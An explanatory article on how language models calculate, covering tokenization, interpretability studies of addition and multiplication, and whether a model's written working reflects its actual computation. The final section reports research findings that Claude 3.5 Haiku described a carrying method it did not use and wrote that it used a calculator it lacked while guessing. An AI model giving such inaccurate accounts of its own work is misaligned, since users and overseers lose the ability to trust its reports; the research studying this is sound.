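# How reliable language models are at calculation, and how to verify their numbers

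## How does a language model come to state a number?

A language model, the kind of computer program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. People now ask these chatbots for totals, percentages, medicine doses and forecasts. Unless the model hands the work to outside software, it produces the digits of a number by the same process as the words around them. Any method it has for addition was learned during training, not written by a programmer. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), models learn their own strategies as they are trained on large amounts of data. Those strategies lie in the billions of computations behind each word, and developers mostly do not understand them. A fluent reply is therefore little evidence that the number in it is right.

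### Tokens, layers and the forward pass

Software first splits the text of a question into tokens, the units that a model reads and writes. A token may be a common word, a piece of a rarer word, a punctuation mark, or one or more digits. Models differ in how they split numbers. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann, 2025) illustrates this with the sum 147 + 255 = 402 and three small open models. Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B read 147 as three tokens, 1, 4 and 7, and must produce the answer as 4, then 0, then 2. Llama-3-8B reads 147 as one token and produces 402 as one token.

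Both designs are common. Google's PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models use one token per digit, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama models and OpenAI's open models have a separate token for every number of one to three digits. In *AI-rithmetic* (2026), Bie, Dick and colleagues report that GPT-5 uses the three-digit scheme. They infer a similar scheme for Claude Opus 4.1, and one token per digit for Gemini 2.5, from the token counts that the providers' software returns.

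In the three-digit scheme, the software groups digits from the left, whereas people place commas from the right. So 12345 becomes 123 and 45, and 123456 becomes 123 and 456. The token 123 stands for 123 hundreds in the first number and 123 thousands in the second, so its value depends on how many digits follow. *IGC* (2025), a paper on building a calculator into Llama 3.1, points out that this is much harder to learn than a fixed position would be. *Tokenization counts* (2024) gave early evidence, from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, that the direction of grouping affects how well models calculate.

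Each token enters the network as a long list of numbers. The network is a stack of layers, with dozens in a large model. In each layer, an operation called attention adds information from earlier tokens to each token's list, and a second operation then transforms each list separately. The last layer produces a score for every token the model could write next. The software then picks either the highest-scoring token or a random one, with high scores more likely to be drawn. Because of this random draw, the same question can get different numbers when it is asked again.

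One such trip through the layers is called a forward pass. The software then adds the new token to the text and runs the network on the longer text. If each digit is a separate token, the answer 402 takes three forward passes. The first starts from "147 + 255 =" and produces the 4, the second starts from "147 + 255 = 4" and produces the 0, and the third produces the 2. If the first pass produces a 3 instead, the 3 stays in the text, and the later passes must continue from it.

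A forward pass does a lot of computation in parallel but only a limited amount in sequence, where each step has to wait for the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures the sequential part by the longest chain of elementary operations between input and output. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, the paper gives an upper bound of 11,662 operations. A single layer uses many of these on one round of attention and transformation, and the network's design fixes the limit however hard the question is. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar measure to open models and finds that the limit has risen only slowly in recent years.

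### Why the leading digit is awkward

Schoolchildren add from the right because carries travel from the right. Number the columns from the units upwards, starting at 0. Let tᵢ be the sum of the two digits in column i, and cᵢ the carry that arrives from the column to its right, with c₀ = 0. Then

- the digit to write is sᵢ = (tᵢ + cᵢ) mod 10, the remainder after dividing by 10;
- the carry to pass on is cᵢ₊₁ = ⌊(tᵢ + cᵢ) / 10⌋, which for two numbers is either 0 or 1.

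In 147 + 255, the units give 7 + 5 = 12, which is a 2 and a carry of 1. The tens give 4 + 5 = 9, and the carry makes it 10, which is a 0 and a carry of 1. The hundreds give 1 + 2 = 3, and the carry makes it 4, so the sum is 402.

A model that writes from left to right has to produce the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402 first, although that digit depends on the columns to its right. The tens column alone doesn't determine it, because a column that adds to 9 passes on whatever carry it receives. Changing 147 to 144 makes the sum 399, which differs from 402 in every digit.

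Two random digits add to exactly 9 one time in ten, so the next column to the right is enough to determine the carry in 90 percent of cases, and the next two columns are enough in 99 percent. A model could therefore get most additions right by using only those columns, even though this shortcut is wrong in principle. The remaining errors would look arbitrary to anyone who did not know that they involve columns adding to 9.

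With larger tokens, the same problem appears in longer numbers. Llama-3 can write 402 as a single token, but in 147501 + 255499 = 403000 the first token has to be 403, which includes a 1 carried from adding the last three digits of each number.

A model could still add in one forward pass. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that addition and multiplication can be done by circuits whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the number of digits, so doubling the digits adds only a few steps. Bie and colleagues also place basic arithmetic among the tasks that current architectures can in principle solve exactly. What models actually learn is an open question, because training doesn't require an exact method when an approximate one predicts most of the text correctly.

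### Three routes to a number

A direct answer is a number that the model writes without first writing out any steps or using outside help. Researchers usually ask for one explicitly. Bie and colleagues, for example, end their question with "Write just the answer." The model then has to do all the arithmetic in the few forward passes that produce the digits.

Writing out the steps of a calculation lets a model use intermediate results in later steps. If it first writes "7 + 5 = 12, write 2, carry 1", the carry is now part of the text, and the next forward pass can start from it. In the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, results from later layers can reach earlier layers only through a token the model has written. Each written step therefore lets the model continue the calculation with another pass through all its layers. The model can also work through the columns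 from right to left, so that each carry is ready when it is needed, and copy out the result at the end. Researchers call steps written before the answer chain of thought, and Ni (2026), in *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, compares them to an external working memory. Steps written after the answer cannot have helped produce it, though they may look the same.

The third route is a tool call. The model writes a request in an agreed format, such as a line of Python code. The surrounding software runs the code and inserts the result into the text, and the model continues writing from there. Ordinary software does the arithmetic, but the model still determines which calculation is run, and it still generates the number in the final reply token by token, like any other text.

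Users often cannot tell which route a number took. Many current models write their working in separate text that the product hides or shortens. Ni ran Google's Gemini 3 on one set of numerical tasks at two settings. At the high setting, the model wrote 6,084 tokens of hidden working per request and then a 38-token reply. At the minimal setting, it wrote no hidden working and a 169-token reply. Counting the hidden working, it wrote about 36 times as much to produce the shorter reply. Users can't reliably infer the route from the presence of a calculator either, because a model with access to one may still do a small multiplication itself, as Sato (2026) observes in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*. Unless the user or the developer fixes the route, the model's output determines it in each case.

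### From question to total

Suppose a shopper asks, "I'm buying three things at $24, $38 and $65, with 17% off everything. What do I pay after 8% sales tax?" Getting from this question to a total takes three stages.

In the first stage, setting up, the model has to turn the sentence into a calculation: add the prices, keep 83 percent of the sum, then add 8 percent of what is left, or (24 + 38 + 65) × 0.83 × 1.08. In the second stage, calculating, the prices add up to $127, the discount lowers that to $105.41, and the tax raises it to $113.8428. In the third stage, reporting, the model rounds to the cent and tells the shopper $113.84.

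Each stage can go wrong on its own.

- A set-up error means choosing the wrong quantities, formula or units, so that the model never poses the right calculation. A tempting one here is to set the 8 against the 17 and take 9 percent off. The arithmetic that follows may be flawless, and the answer is $115.57.
- A calculation error means getting the wrong result for a correctly posed calculation. If the model drops a carry and makes 127 × 0.83 equal to $104.41, the total comes out as $112.76.
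- A reporting error means having the right result available and stating a different one. The calculator returns 113.8428 and the reply says $113.48.

All three wrong totals are within two dollars of the correct one, and none looks absurd. A shopper who sees only the total can't tell whether it is wrong, or which kind of mistake produced it. The remedies differ, though. A calculator prevents only the second kind, because it computes a wrong formula as accurately as a right one and doesn't affect what the model does with the result. Bie and colleagues saw the third kind when a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code sometimes copied the code's answer incorrectly.

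The stages are easiest to separate when the model leaves a record of them in written working or a tool call. In a direct answer, all three happen within the same few forward passes. An observer can sometimes use the size of a mistake to guess where it arose ($115.57 is exactly what 9 percent off would give).

### Strong at proofs, shaky at products

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers. He found it working with the company's model Claude, according to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. A day after its release, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*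 (2026).

Less than a year earlier, Sato had asked OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to multiply 127 by 82 and answer with only the integer. The model gave 10314, but the right answer is 10414. (In the shopper's sum with an 18 percent discount, this error would give $103.14 instead of $104.14.) The same model could write complex fluid dynamics code and had correctly multiplied every pair of whole numbers up to 126.

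These are different models, so Sato's result doesn't show that the newest ones get this particular product wrong. The pattern is still puzzling by comparison with people, who learn to multiply before they learn number theory. Bie and colleagues describe the two skills in people as related and "strongly ordered". Language models don't learn in that order. Ni distinguishes mathematics, which is abstract reasoning and proof, from numeracy, the ability to read, compare and manipulate quantities, and points out that the text models learn from contains many small and round numbers but few long ones. A model can learn a lot about proofs from such text without learning to multiply two arbitrary three-digit numbers reliably.

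The two tasks differed in working conditions at least as much as in subject. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine account, according to which the proof took months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude. Claude could write down as many intermediate steps as it needed, and steps that failed the checker could be replaced. GPT-5.2 had one attempt and only a few forward passes, and it could not write out intermediate steps.

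Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, estimate that without any written reasoning, GPT-5.5 succeeds about half the time on questions that take a person roughly three minutes. That length has been doubling about once a year, so direct answers are improving too. But they argue that most of the gain in capability since GPT-4 has come from reasoning that models write out. A record of great proofs is therefore mainly evidence about written working with checks, and rather weak evidence about a number that a model produces on the spot.

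To learn how a model produces such a number, researchers have to examine the activity inside the network. They look for features, which are patterns of activity that stand for something identifiable, such as "the sum ends in 5". They also train probes, which are small classifiers that read a quantity from the activity. Baeumel and colleagues, for example, trained probes on 4,500 additions to predict each digit of the answer from the activity just before the model wrote the first digit, and tested them on 500 others. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

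## What happens inside a model when it adds or multiplies?

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (March 2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, the company's lightweight model at the time, adds 36 and 59. They describe two sets of features that work in parallel. One produces a rough size for the answer and the other its exact last digit, and together they give 95. When asked how it got the answer, however, the model describes the school method of carrying the 1.

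### Two paths to 95

The second operation in each layer, called the MLP, transforms each token's list separately and consists of thousands of small units called neurons. Single neurons are hard to interpret because most respond to several unrelated things. Lindsey and colleagues therefore trained a second network to imitate Haiku's MLPs using 30 million features, only a few of which are active at any moment. Researchers usually label a feature based on the texts in which it is active.

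For addition, the researchers used a more exact method. They ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, measured how active each feature was at the equals sign, and plotted the results on a grid with one number on each axis. A feature for "the sum is near 92" appears as a diagonal band, because pairs with similar sums, such as 30 + 62 and 50 + 42, lie along a diagonal. A feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" appears as regularly spaced dots.

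The researchers then calculated how strongly the active features influenced one another and the answer, and followed the strongest influences back from 95 to the question. They found two paths:

- On the rough path, features for the approximate size of each number activate a feature for "something near 36 plus something near 60". This one activates "the sum is near 92".
- On the exact path, features for the last digits activate a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9". This one activates "the sum ends in 5".

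The numbers ending in 5 around 92 are 85, 95 and 105, and 95 is the closest. A correct last digit and an estimate less than 5 away from the true sum determine the sum. The rough path adds the approximate values of the full numbers, so its estimate already includes the ten that a schoolchild would carry. If the estimate is too far off, the answer will be wrong by 10 but still end in the right digit.

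The researchers call the "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" feature a lookup table feature because it works like one memorised entry in the addition table for single digits. The network needs these intermediate features because a feature becomes active when a weighted total of its inputs passes a threshold, and a single feature of this kind cannot detect every sum equal to 5, for example, without also responding to other sums. Suppose the first number contributes g(a) to the total and the second contributes h(b). To detect 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, both g(1) + h(4) and g(2) + h(3) must pass the threshold. The same four terms also make up g(1) + h(3) and g(2) + h(4), so at least one of those totals must pass it too, and the feature would respond to 1 + 3 or to 2 + 4. Features that each cover one combination avoid this problem, and a later feature can combine all those that give the same last digit.

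These findings describe the imitation network, which reproduces Haiku imperfectly, so they are hypotheses about Haiku itself. To test them, the researchers change features inside the real model and check whether its output changes as predicted. They report that their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successes capture a small part of what the model does.

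### One lookup feature in tables and citations

Lindsey and colleagues searched ordinary text for places where the "6 plus 9" feature was active, and found some where no sum was written out. In a table of astronomical measurements, it was active where a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes had to end at minute 45. It was also active in a business table whose cost column rose by a nearly constant amount each month.

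The most surprising case was a list of academic references in which the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of any volume is 1959 plus its number, and 1959 + 36 = 1995. The text doesn't mention 1959, so the model must have learned roughly when the journal began. The feature that contributes to 36 + 59 = 95 also contributes the final 5 of the year.

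The researchers tested this by replacing the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9" while the model processed the citation. Since 9 + 9 = 18, the year's last digit should become 8, and the predicted year did change from 1995 to 1998. This is much stronger evidence than a successful probe, because it shows that the model's output depends on the feature.

The model can also use a sum as an intermediate step. For (4 + 5) × 3, it correctly wrote 27. The features for 4 + 5 pushed it towards writing 9, but other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come, and with those active, the model used the 9 in the multiplication. Researchers have not explained how the model recognises that a text calls for addition, or which numbers to add.

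### Numbers as waves

The exact path needs a representation in which 6, 16 and 36 have something in common. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already found one. Parts of a model's activity rise and fall in a regular wave as the number increases. A wave with period 10 has the same value for 6, 16 and 36, and a wave with period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones. For a number n and a period T, the pair

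cos(2πn/T), sin(2πn/T)

gives a position on a circle that n goes around once every T steps. Researchers call these pairs Fourier features, after the mathematical technique of building complicated patterns out of simple waves.

Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2-XL, an early OpenAI model with 48 layers, further on sums of numbers up to 260, after which it answered 99.74 percent of new sums correctly. They then read off the answer the model would have given after each layer. Between layers 20 and 30, that answer was rarely exact but often within 10 of the correct sum. For 15 + 93 = 108, layer 33 raised the scores of all even numbers, and layer 45 raised the scores of numbers ending in 8. Such changes in the scores can be described as waves along the number line, with long waves giving the answer's approximate size and short waves selecting the exact number.

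They then filtered out either the long or the short waves from the two kinds of operation in a layer. The table gives the model's accuracy after each change.

| Waves removed | From attention | From the MLPs | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long waves (approximate size) | 99.12% | 35.89% | 5.94% |
| Short waves (remainders) | 78.36% | 98.10% | 27.08% |

The model's wrong answers also fit this explanation. Without long waves in the MLPs, it was often off by 10, 50 or 100, which left the last digit correct. Its errors were smaller than 6 when the short waves were missing from attention instead.

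The extra training makes GPT-2-XL an artificial case, so the researchers also examined GPT-J and Phi-2, without extra training, and found similar waves. They couldn't look inside GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, but every wrong sum they observed from those two was off by a multiple of 10. This is at most weak evidence of similar waves, because a person who forgets to carry into the tens column also gets an answer that is off by 10.

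The waves seem to come from training on ordinary text. A GPT-2-XL trained only on addition, from random weights, showed no short waves and reached 94.44 percent accuracy. A smaller GPT-2 trained the same way reached 53.95 percent. When Zhou and colleagues gave the smaller model the number representations of a model trained on ordinary text and kept them fixed, it reached 100 percent.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found waves with periods 2, 5 and 10 in every language model they examined, and even in a plain count of how often each number occurs in a body of text. A count can't add, so the presence of a wave proves little by itself. They also compared a transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network, trained on the same data. The LSTM had the stronger wave at period 10, but a probe could not read the last digit from its number representations any better than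 chance, because larger differences between numbers with the same last digit obscured the wave. The transformer scored 85 on a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect.

### The helix and the Clock method

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) combined the waves into one formula and proposed how models use them to add. They studied GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B on the 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models answered 80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 percent of the sums correctly, respectively.

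In their account, a model represents a number a by nine quantities, namely the number itself and a cosine and sine for each of the periods 2, 5, 10 and 100:

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

The activity that represents a is then roughly C·B(a), where C is a table of weights fitted to the particular model and layer. A circle combined with a straight line makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring, and the researchers call the structure a generalised helix.

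Each circle works like a clock dial. On the dial with period 10, each unit is a turn of 360° / 10 = 36°. The number 36 is at 36 × 36° = 1296°, or three full turns and 216°. The number 59 is at 59 × 36° = 2124°, or five full turns and 324°. Adding the two remaining angles gives 540°, or one full turn and 180°. Since 180° / 36° = 5, the sum ends in 5.

A network stores cosines and sines and has no angles to add directly. But the school formulas for the sum of two angles give the new position from the old ones:

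- cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β
- sin(α + β) = sin α cos β + cos α sin β

With α = 216° and β = 324°, the cosine of α + β is (−0.809)(0.809) − (−0.588)(−0.588) = −1 and the sine is (−0.588)(0.809) + (−0.809)(−0.588) = 0. These values correspond to 180°, as before.

The same calculation on all four dials looks like this:

| Period | Turn per unit | 36 | 59 | Sum | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
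| 2 | 180° | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 72° | 288° | 0° | multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 36° | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 3.6° | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 |

The dial with period 100 already reads 95, but the other dials are still needed because neighbouring numbers on it are only 3.6° apart. If every dial were off by 10°, this one would read almost 98, while the other three would still be closest to the right mark. The short periods correct the long one, much as the last-digit path in Haiku corrects the rough path.

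Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the Clock method, a name from earlier work on small networks that do modular addition, where numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. They assign each step to particular layers of GPT-J. Attention copies the helices for both numbers to the last token, mostly in layers 9 to 14. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 then produce the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for possible answers.

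Their main evidence comes from patching, which means copying activity from one run of a model into another. They ran a model on a sum with the wrong first number, then inserted the activity from a run with the right one and measured how much the score of the right answer rose. It rose by 8.34 when they inserted the complete activity, by 7.21 when they inserted only the nine-part helix, and by 6.13 when they inserted a general-purpose statistical summary with nine parts. Removing the helix from the activity did about as much damage as removing all the activity.

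There is therefore good evidence that models use the helix, but weaker evidence that they combine two helices exactly by the Clock formulas, particularly for Pythia and Llama, where the researchers infer this mainly from finding a helix for the sum. Other researchers had already found another circle-based method, called Pizza, in small networks.

### An addition module in Llama 3.1 8B

A team led from Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of AI models, found the neurons that combine the dials in Llama 3.1 8B (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026, *Arithmetic in the Wild*). They started with questions such as "what month is six months after August?" Llama treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, all within one forward pass. Earlier work had shown that models represent the months as a circle of twelve, but Llama does not use the obvious method of going halfway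 around it.

The researchers showed this by patching, or copying the relevant activity from one question into another. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer February. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition, the model tended to write 14. It sometimes wrote 114, perhaps because sums of months never need a hundreds digit. The results also differed for 9 and 21, although both stand for September, so the activity at this point represented a number and not yet a month.

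In 63 percent of these transfers from months to addition, the model output the correct sum. That figure includes questions the model had answered wrongly. For "twenty months after October", the model could represent the correct sum, 30, internally and still fail to convert it to June. Subtracting twelves seems to be the weak step. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), a follow-up on the same model, reports 100 percent accuracy on months when the sum is at most 12, but only 36.3 percent over all sums up to 96.

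The addition takes place in layer 18, mostly in 28 neurons, which make up about 0.2 percent of the neurons in that layer's MLP. When Feucht and colleagues switched off these 28, accuracy on ordinary sums of numbers from 1 to 100 fell from 95 to 24 percent. When they switched off all the layer's other neurons instead, accuracy fell only to 86 percent, and most of the new errors were in sums of two large numbers. The researchers suspect that they missed some neurons with long periods.

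The neurons form separate groups for the periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. Each neuron in this kind of MLP multiplies two readings of its input, and the formulas for adding angles require multiplication. For example, in questions about the time of day, one neuron has a reading that responds when the starting hour is a multiple of 5, and another that responds when the number of hours to add leaves a remainder of 1 after division by 5. No single neuron computes the sum, but for "four hours after 18:00", the outputs of the neurons in each group add up to an arrow that points to the position of 22 on that group's dial.

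Two of the neurons deal only with whether a number is odd or even. Switching off just these two made the model spread probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, such as 13 and 15 when the answer was 14. This confirms the role of short periods inferred from the dial table.

The researchers could also change the model's answers by turning the dials themselves, but only by amplifying them to about ten times their natural size. For this reason, Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, the company's plain-language account of the work, calls the story "compelling, but incomplete". It is also uncertain how widely other models divide the computation in the same way. Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-2-XL computes remainders mainly with attention, whereas Llama uses these MLP neurons.

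### A bag of heuristics or an algorithm?

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) argue in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* that models do arithmetic with a large collection of simple rules, each of which favours some answers a little, rather than with a coherent procedure. They call this collection a "bag of heuristics". They studied all four basic operations in Llama 3 (8B and 70B), Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J.

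The paper's running example is 226 − 68 = 158. One neuron is active when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of all the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when the first number is even, or when the result leaves a certain remainder after division by a given number. Each rule alone leaves many possible answers, and the model outputs 158 because it satisfies the most rules.

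To find the neurons, the researchers patched them one at a time and measured the effect on the answer. In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5 percent, were enough to reproduce most of the model's arithmetic. An automatic procedure matched 91 percent of these to a heuristic that a person can describe. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered accuracy from 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy fell more on problems that the heuristic covered than on others. It also fell much more when the researchers switched off neurons from several heuristics that applied to the same problem than when they switched off the same number from heuristics that did not apply to it.

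Problems that the model got wrong had more applicable rules on average than problems it got right, but the rules' combined push towards the correct answer was slightly weaker. An exact algorithm wouldn't fail this way, which is a good argument for the researchers' position. They acknowledge that they defined the categories of heuristics themselves, so their labels may reflect human ideas of a rule as much as the model's own structure.

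*Modular Arithmetic* (Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2025) instead describes a more orderly process, with separate groups of neurons for the units, tens and hundreds digits in both of the same Llama 3 models and in OLMo 2 7B. Llama writes a three-digit number as one token, so its output format doesn't force it to treat the digits separately. When the researchers gave a model the sum 347 + 231 = 578 and replaced the activity of the units group with its activity during 261 + 512 = 773, the answer became 573, with only the last digit changed.

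The swap did not always work. In Llama 3 8B, it produced exactly the intended answer in 51 percent of additions for the units, 33 percent for the tens and 68.5 percent for the hundreds. In the 70B model, the figures were 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. The groups are also large, covering on average about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in those layers.

None of these sums involved a carry. When Baeumel and colleagues swapped in the units-digit activity from 347 + 415, where 7 + 5 makes 12, the model's answer tended to shift from 578 to 572. A carry would have made it 582. So some other part of the network must handle carries, and the study did not find it.

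Yan (2025), in *Addition in Four Movements*, tracked when information becomes readable across the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B Instruct. Probes could detect the form of the sum by about layer 14, carries and the total almost perfectly by layer 19, and the separate digits of the answer after about layer 28. The correct answer usually became the top candidate only near the end, most often at layer 30. This resembles a procedure with stages and, unlike the swaps, includes carries. But Yan acknowledges that the evidence is purely correlational. Anything that represents both numbers contains enough information for a probe to work out the carry.

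Most of these findings are compatible. They come largely from closely related Llama models, so they are unlikely to describe entirely different methods. A rule that favours results from 900 to 999 is also a rule for the hundreds digit 9. Baeumel and colleagues examined the most responsive neurons in their digit groups and found such heuristics where one would expect them, with an even-number rule in the units group and the 900 to 999 rule in the hundreds group. Individually, the neurons in Goodfire's addition module also look like crude rules, and only their sum gives a position on a dial. A bag of heuristics is a reasonable description of the single neurons, and the Clock method may describe what many of them do together.

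The remaining disagreement is partly about the word "algorithm". The addition module is an algorithm in the sense of an organised series of steps whose intermediate results other parts of the network use. Nobody has found an algorithm in these models in the stricter sense of a procedure that is exact for numbers of any length, like the one taught in school. Nikankin and colleagues are right in that sense, which is the one that matters most for reliability. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified understanding of how models do arithmetic as an open problem.

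### Why multiplication is harder

Multiplication is less well understood than addition, and the methods above suit it less well. The last digit is still easy to get. For 36 × 59 = 2124, it follows from 6 × 9 = 54, which a lookup feature could store. But the rough path has to be far more precise. Numbers with the same last digit are 10 apart, so an estimate can be off by up to 5 and still pick out the right one. That margin is about 5 percent for the sum 36 + 59 = 95, but less than a quarter of a percent for the product 2124.

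The error that Sato observed in GPT-5.2 is consistent with this account. The model's answer to 127 × 82 was exactly 100 too low, so the last two digits were correct and the answer was within 1 percent of the true product. One wrong answer isn't enough to determine what method the model used.

The Clock method doesn't carry over directly either. Adding two numbers means adding their angles, but multiplying 36 by 59 would mean repeating the turn for 36 another 58 times. When Kantamneni and Tegmark tried their helix on multiplying a number by 1.5, it did worse than the general-purpose summary, scoring 5.16 against 6.65. They conclude that number representations may have structure that the helix misses.

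Nikankin and colleagues found heuristics in multiplication and division. Roughly 45 percent of the important neurons for each operation were specific to it, so a model does not simply reuse its adding machinery. Deng and colleagues reach a similar view in *Language Models Are Symbolic Learners in Arithmetic* by studying how models learn to multiply. Accuracy is U-shaped across the digits of the product, with the lowest accuracy in the middle. The researchers explain that models first learn shortcuts that need only a few of the input tokens and add more complicated patterns later. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two factors, and the first digit depends mostly on their leading digits, but a middle digit depends on almost all the digits of both factors.

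*Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) favors a more algorithmic explanation. It breaks the multiplication of a long number by a single digit into small subtasks, such as multiplying one pair of digits or finding the carry from the next column, and tracks how well a transformer learns each digit during training. However, the subtasks are based on how people multiply, so the breakdown is as much an assumption of the analysis as a finding.

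In the most recent study, *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave several small models 16,991 multiplications and examined the wrong answers. Noisy carries, which can explain errors in addition, did not explain these errors. When small Qwen models got a digit near the right-hand end wrong, it usually still had the correct parity (odd or even). The researchers infer, without having looked inside the models, that these models track parity more reliably than the exact digit. This is what one would expect if numbers are stored on several dials and the dial with period 2 has the widest spacing.

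### Longer numbers and larger models

Almost all of this work concerns answers that fit into one token and come from a single forward pass. The Haiku trace and the helix study used numbers below 100. Researchers found the heuristics and the digit groups in problems with numbers up to about 1,000, the limit for a single token in Llama 3. Even Llama needs several forward passes for longer sums, so carries from later digits become a problem again.

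Baeumel and colleagues examined Gemma 2 9B, which writes one digit per token. When it was about to write the hundreds digit of a three-digit sum, most neurons in its late layers responded to the hundreds column. A smaller group responded to the tens column for a few layers, and none responded to the units column. This matches the shortcut of working out the carry from just the next column to the right. The shortcut gives the correct carry in about 95 percent of random cases, but fails when the tens digits add up to 9 and the units produce a carry.

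Fu and colleagues found that the length of the numbers also affects which representations a model learns. When they trained models from scratch on sums that span several tokens, each output token was the remainder after dividing a sum by 1,000, and the models developed circular representations. On sums that fit into one token, the representations depended on details of the training method.

The circular representations also appear in large models. Fu and colleagues could read remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 almost perfectly from models with between 124 million and 671 billion parameters (the values set during training). But a remainder is only part of what a model needs to calculate an answer. The largest open model in which any of these researchers changed the answer by altering neurons is Llama 3 70B, from 2024, where the digit swaps succeeded about half as often as in the 8B version.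 Claude 3.5 Haiku, also from 2024, is the only commercial model whose additions they traced internally.

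## Can a model's written working be believed?

Chatbots can explain their calculations either in steps written before the answer or in an explanation given afterwards. Only steps written before the answer can have helped produce it, and even those may not have. Researchers call written working faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### Explanations that follow the answer

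Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. When they asked how it got that, it said it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens to make 9. The researchers traced how the model produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as for the bare sum, which combine a rough estimate with an exact last digit. The model's description is partly right, since it uses a memorised result for numbers ending in 6 and 9, but the researchers found no step in the trace that carries a 1 into the tens column.

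According to the researchers, the model learns to add and learns to explain addition through different processes. It learns to explain by imitating its training text, where people describe the method they were taught. It learns to add because training adjusts the network until its predictions are right, which can produce any internal method that works. The method it describes need not match the one it uses, so a model can have a skill without being able to describe accurately how the skill works.

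### People's reports of their own arithmetic

People may also be wrong about how they do sums, at least very small ones. In *Fast automated counting procedures in addition problem solving*, Uittenhove, Thevenot and Barrouillet (2016) timed 90 students on all 81 sums of two numbers from 1 to 9, and in a separate session asked them how they had solved each one. Most psychologists assume that adults remember that 2 + 4 is 6, and 51 of the students reported remembering nearly all the sums up to 10.

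But their response times suggest that they solved the smallest sums by counting. Remembering 4 + 3 shouldn't take much longer than remembering 2 + 1, but counting should. For sums of two different numbers from 1 to 4, these 51 students took on average 47 milliseconds longer for each unit added to the total. Most of the other sums up to 10 showed no such increase. Uittenhove and colleagues conclude that people count so quickly on the smallest sums that they don't notice it, and mistake the result for a memory.

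The psychologists Chen and Campbell dispute this. They reviewed the evidence in 2018 and saw no reason to give up the idea that adults remember small sums. If adults do remember them, the students' reports may have been accurate. Thevenot and Barrouillet replied in *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory or automated counting procedures?* (2020) that the review reached some of its conclusions by leaving out relevant sums.

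Psychologists don't take people's reports of how they calculate at face value. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) proposed that people who think aloud put into words the information they are attending to in short-term memory. They would have nothing to report about a process too fast or automatic to attend to. Asking for a report can also change how people calculate, which is why Uittenhove and colleagues collected their reports separately. In *Retrieval or non-retrieval strategies in mental addition?*, Thevenot, Fanget and Fayol developed a test that uses neither reports nor response times.

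People also sometimes describe a sum differently from how they did it, though this probably affects more sums in a model. Many people would add 36 and 59 in steps slow enough to notice, and could then describe those steps fairly well. Haiku produces 95 without writing any intermediate result, so when it is asked to explain the sum, the text before it contains only the question and the answer.

### Three traced calculations

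Lindsey and colleagues also examined steps that Haiku wrote before its answer. In one problem, it had to find the square root of 0.64. The trace shows that it really did so by taking the square root of 64, so this step was faithful.

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't work out directly. Its written working included using a calculator, which it didn't have. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation and concluded that the model was guessing. They can't rule out some computation that their method missed, such as one that favoured values close to 1 or −1, which are the most likely cosines for a random number.

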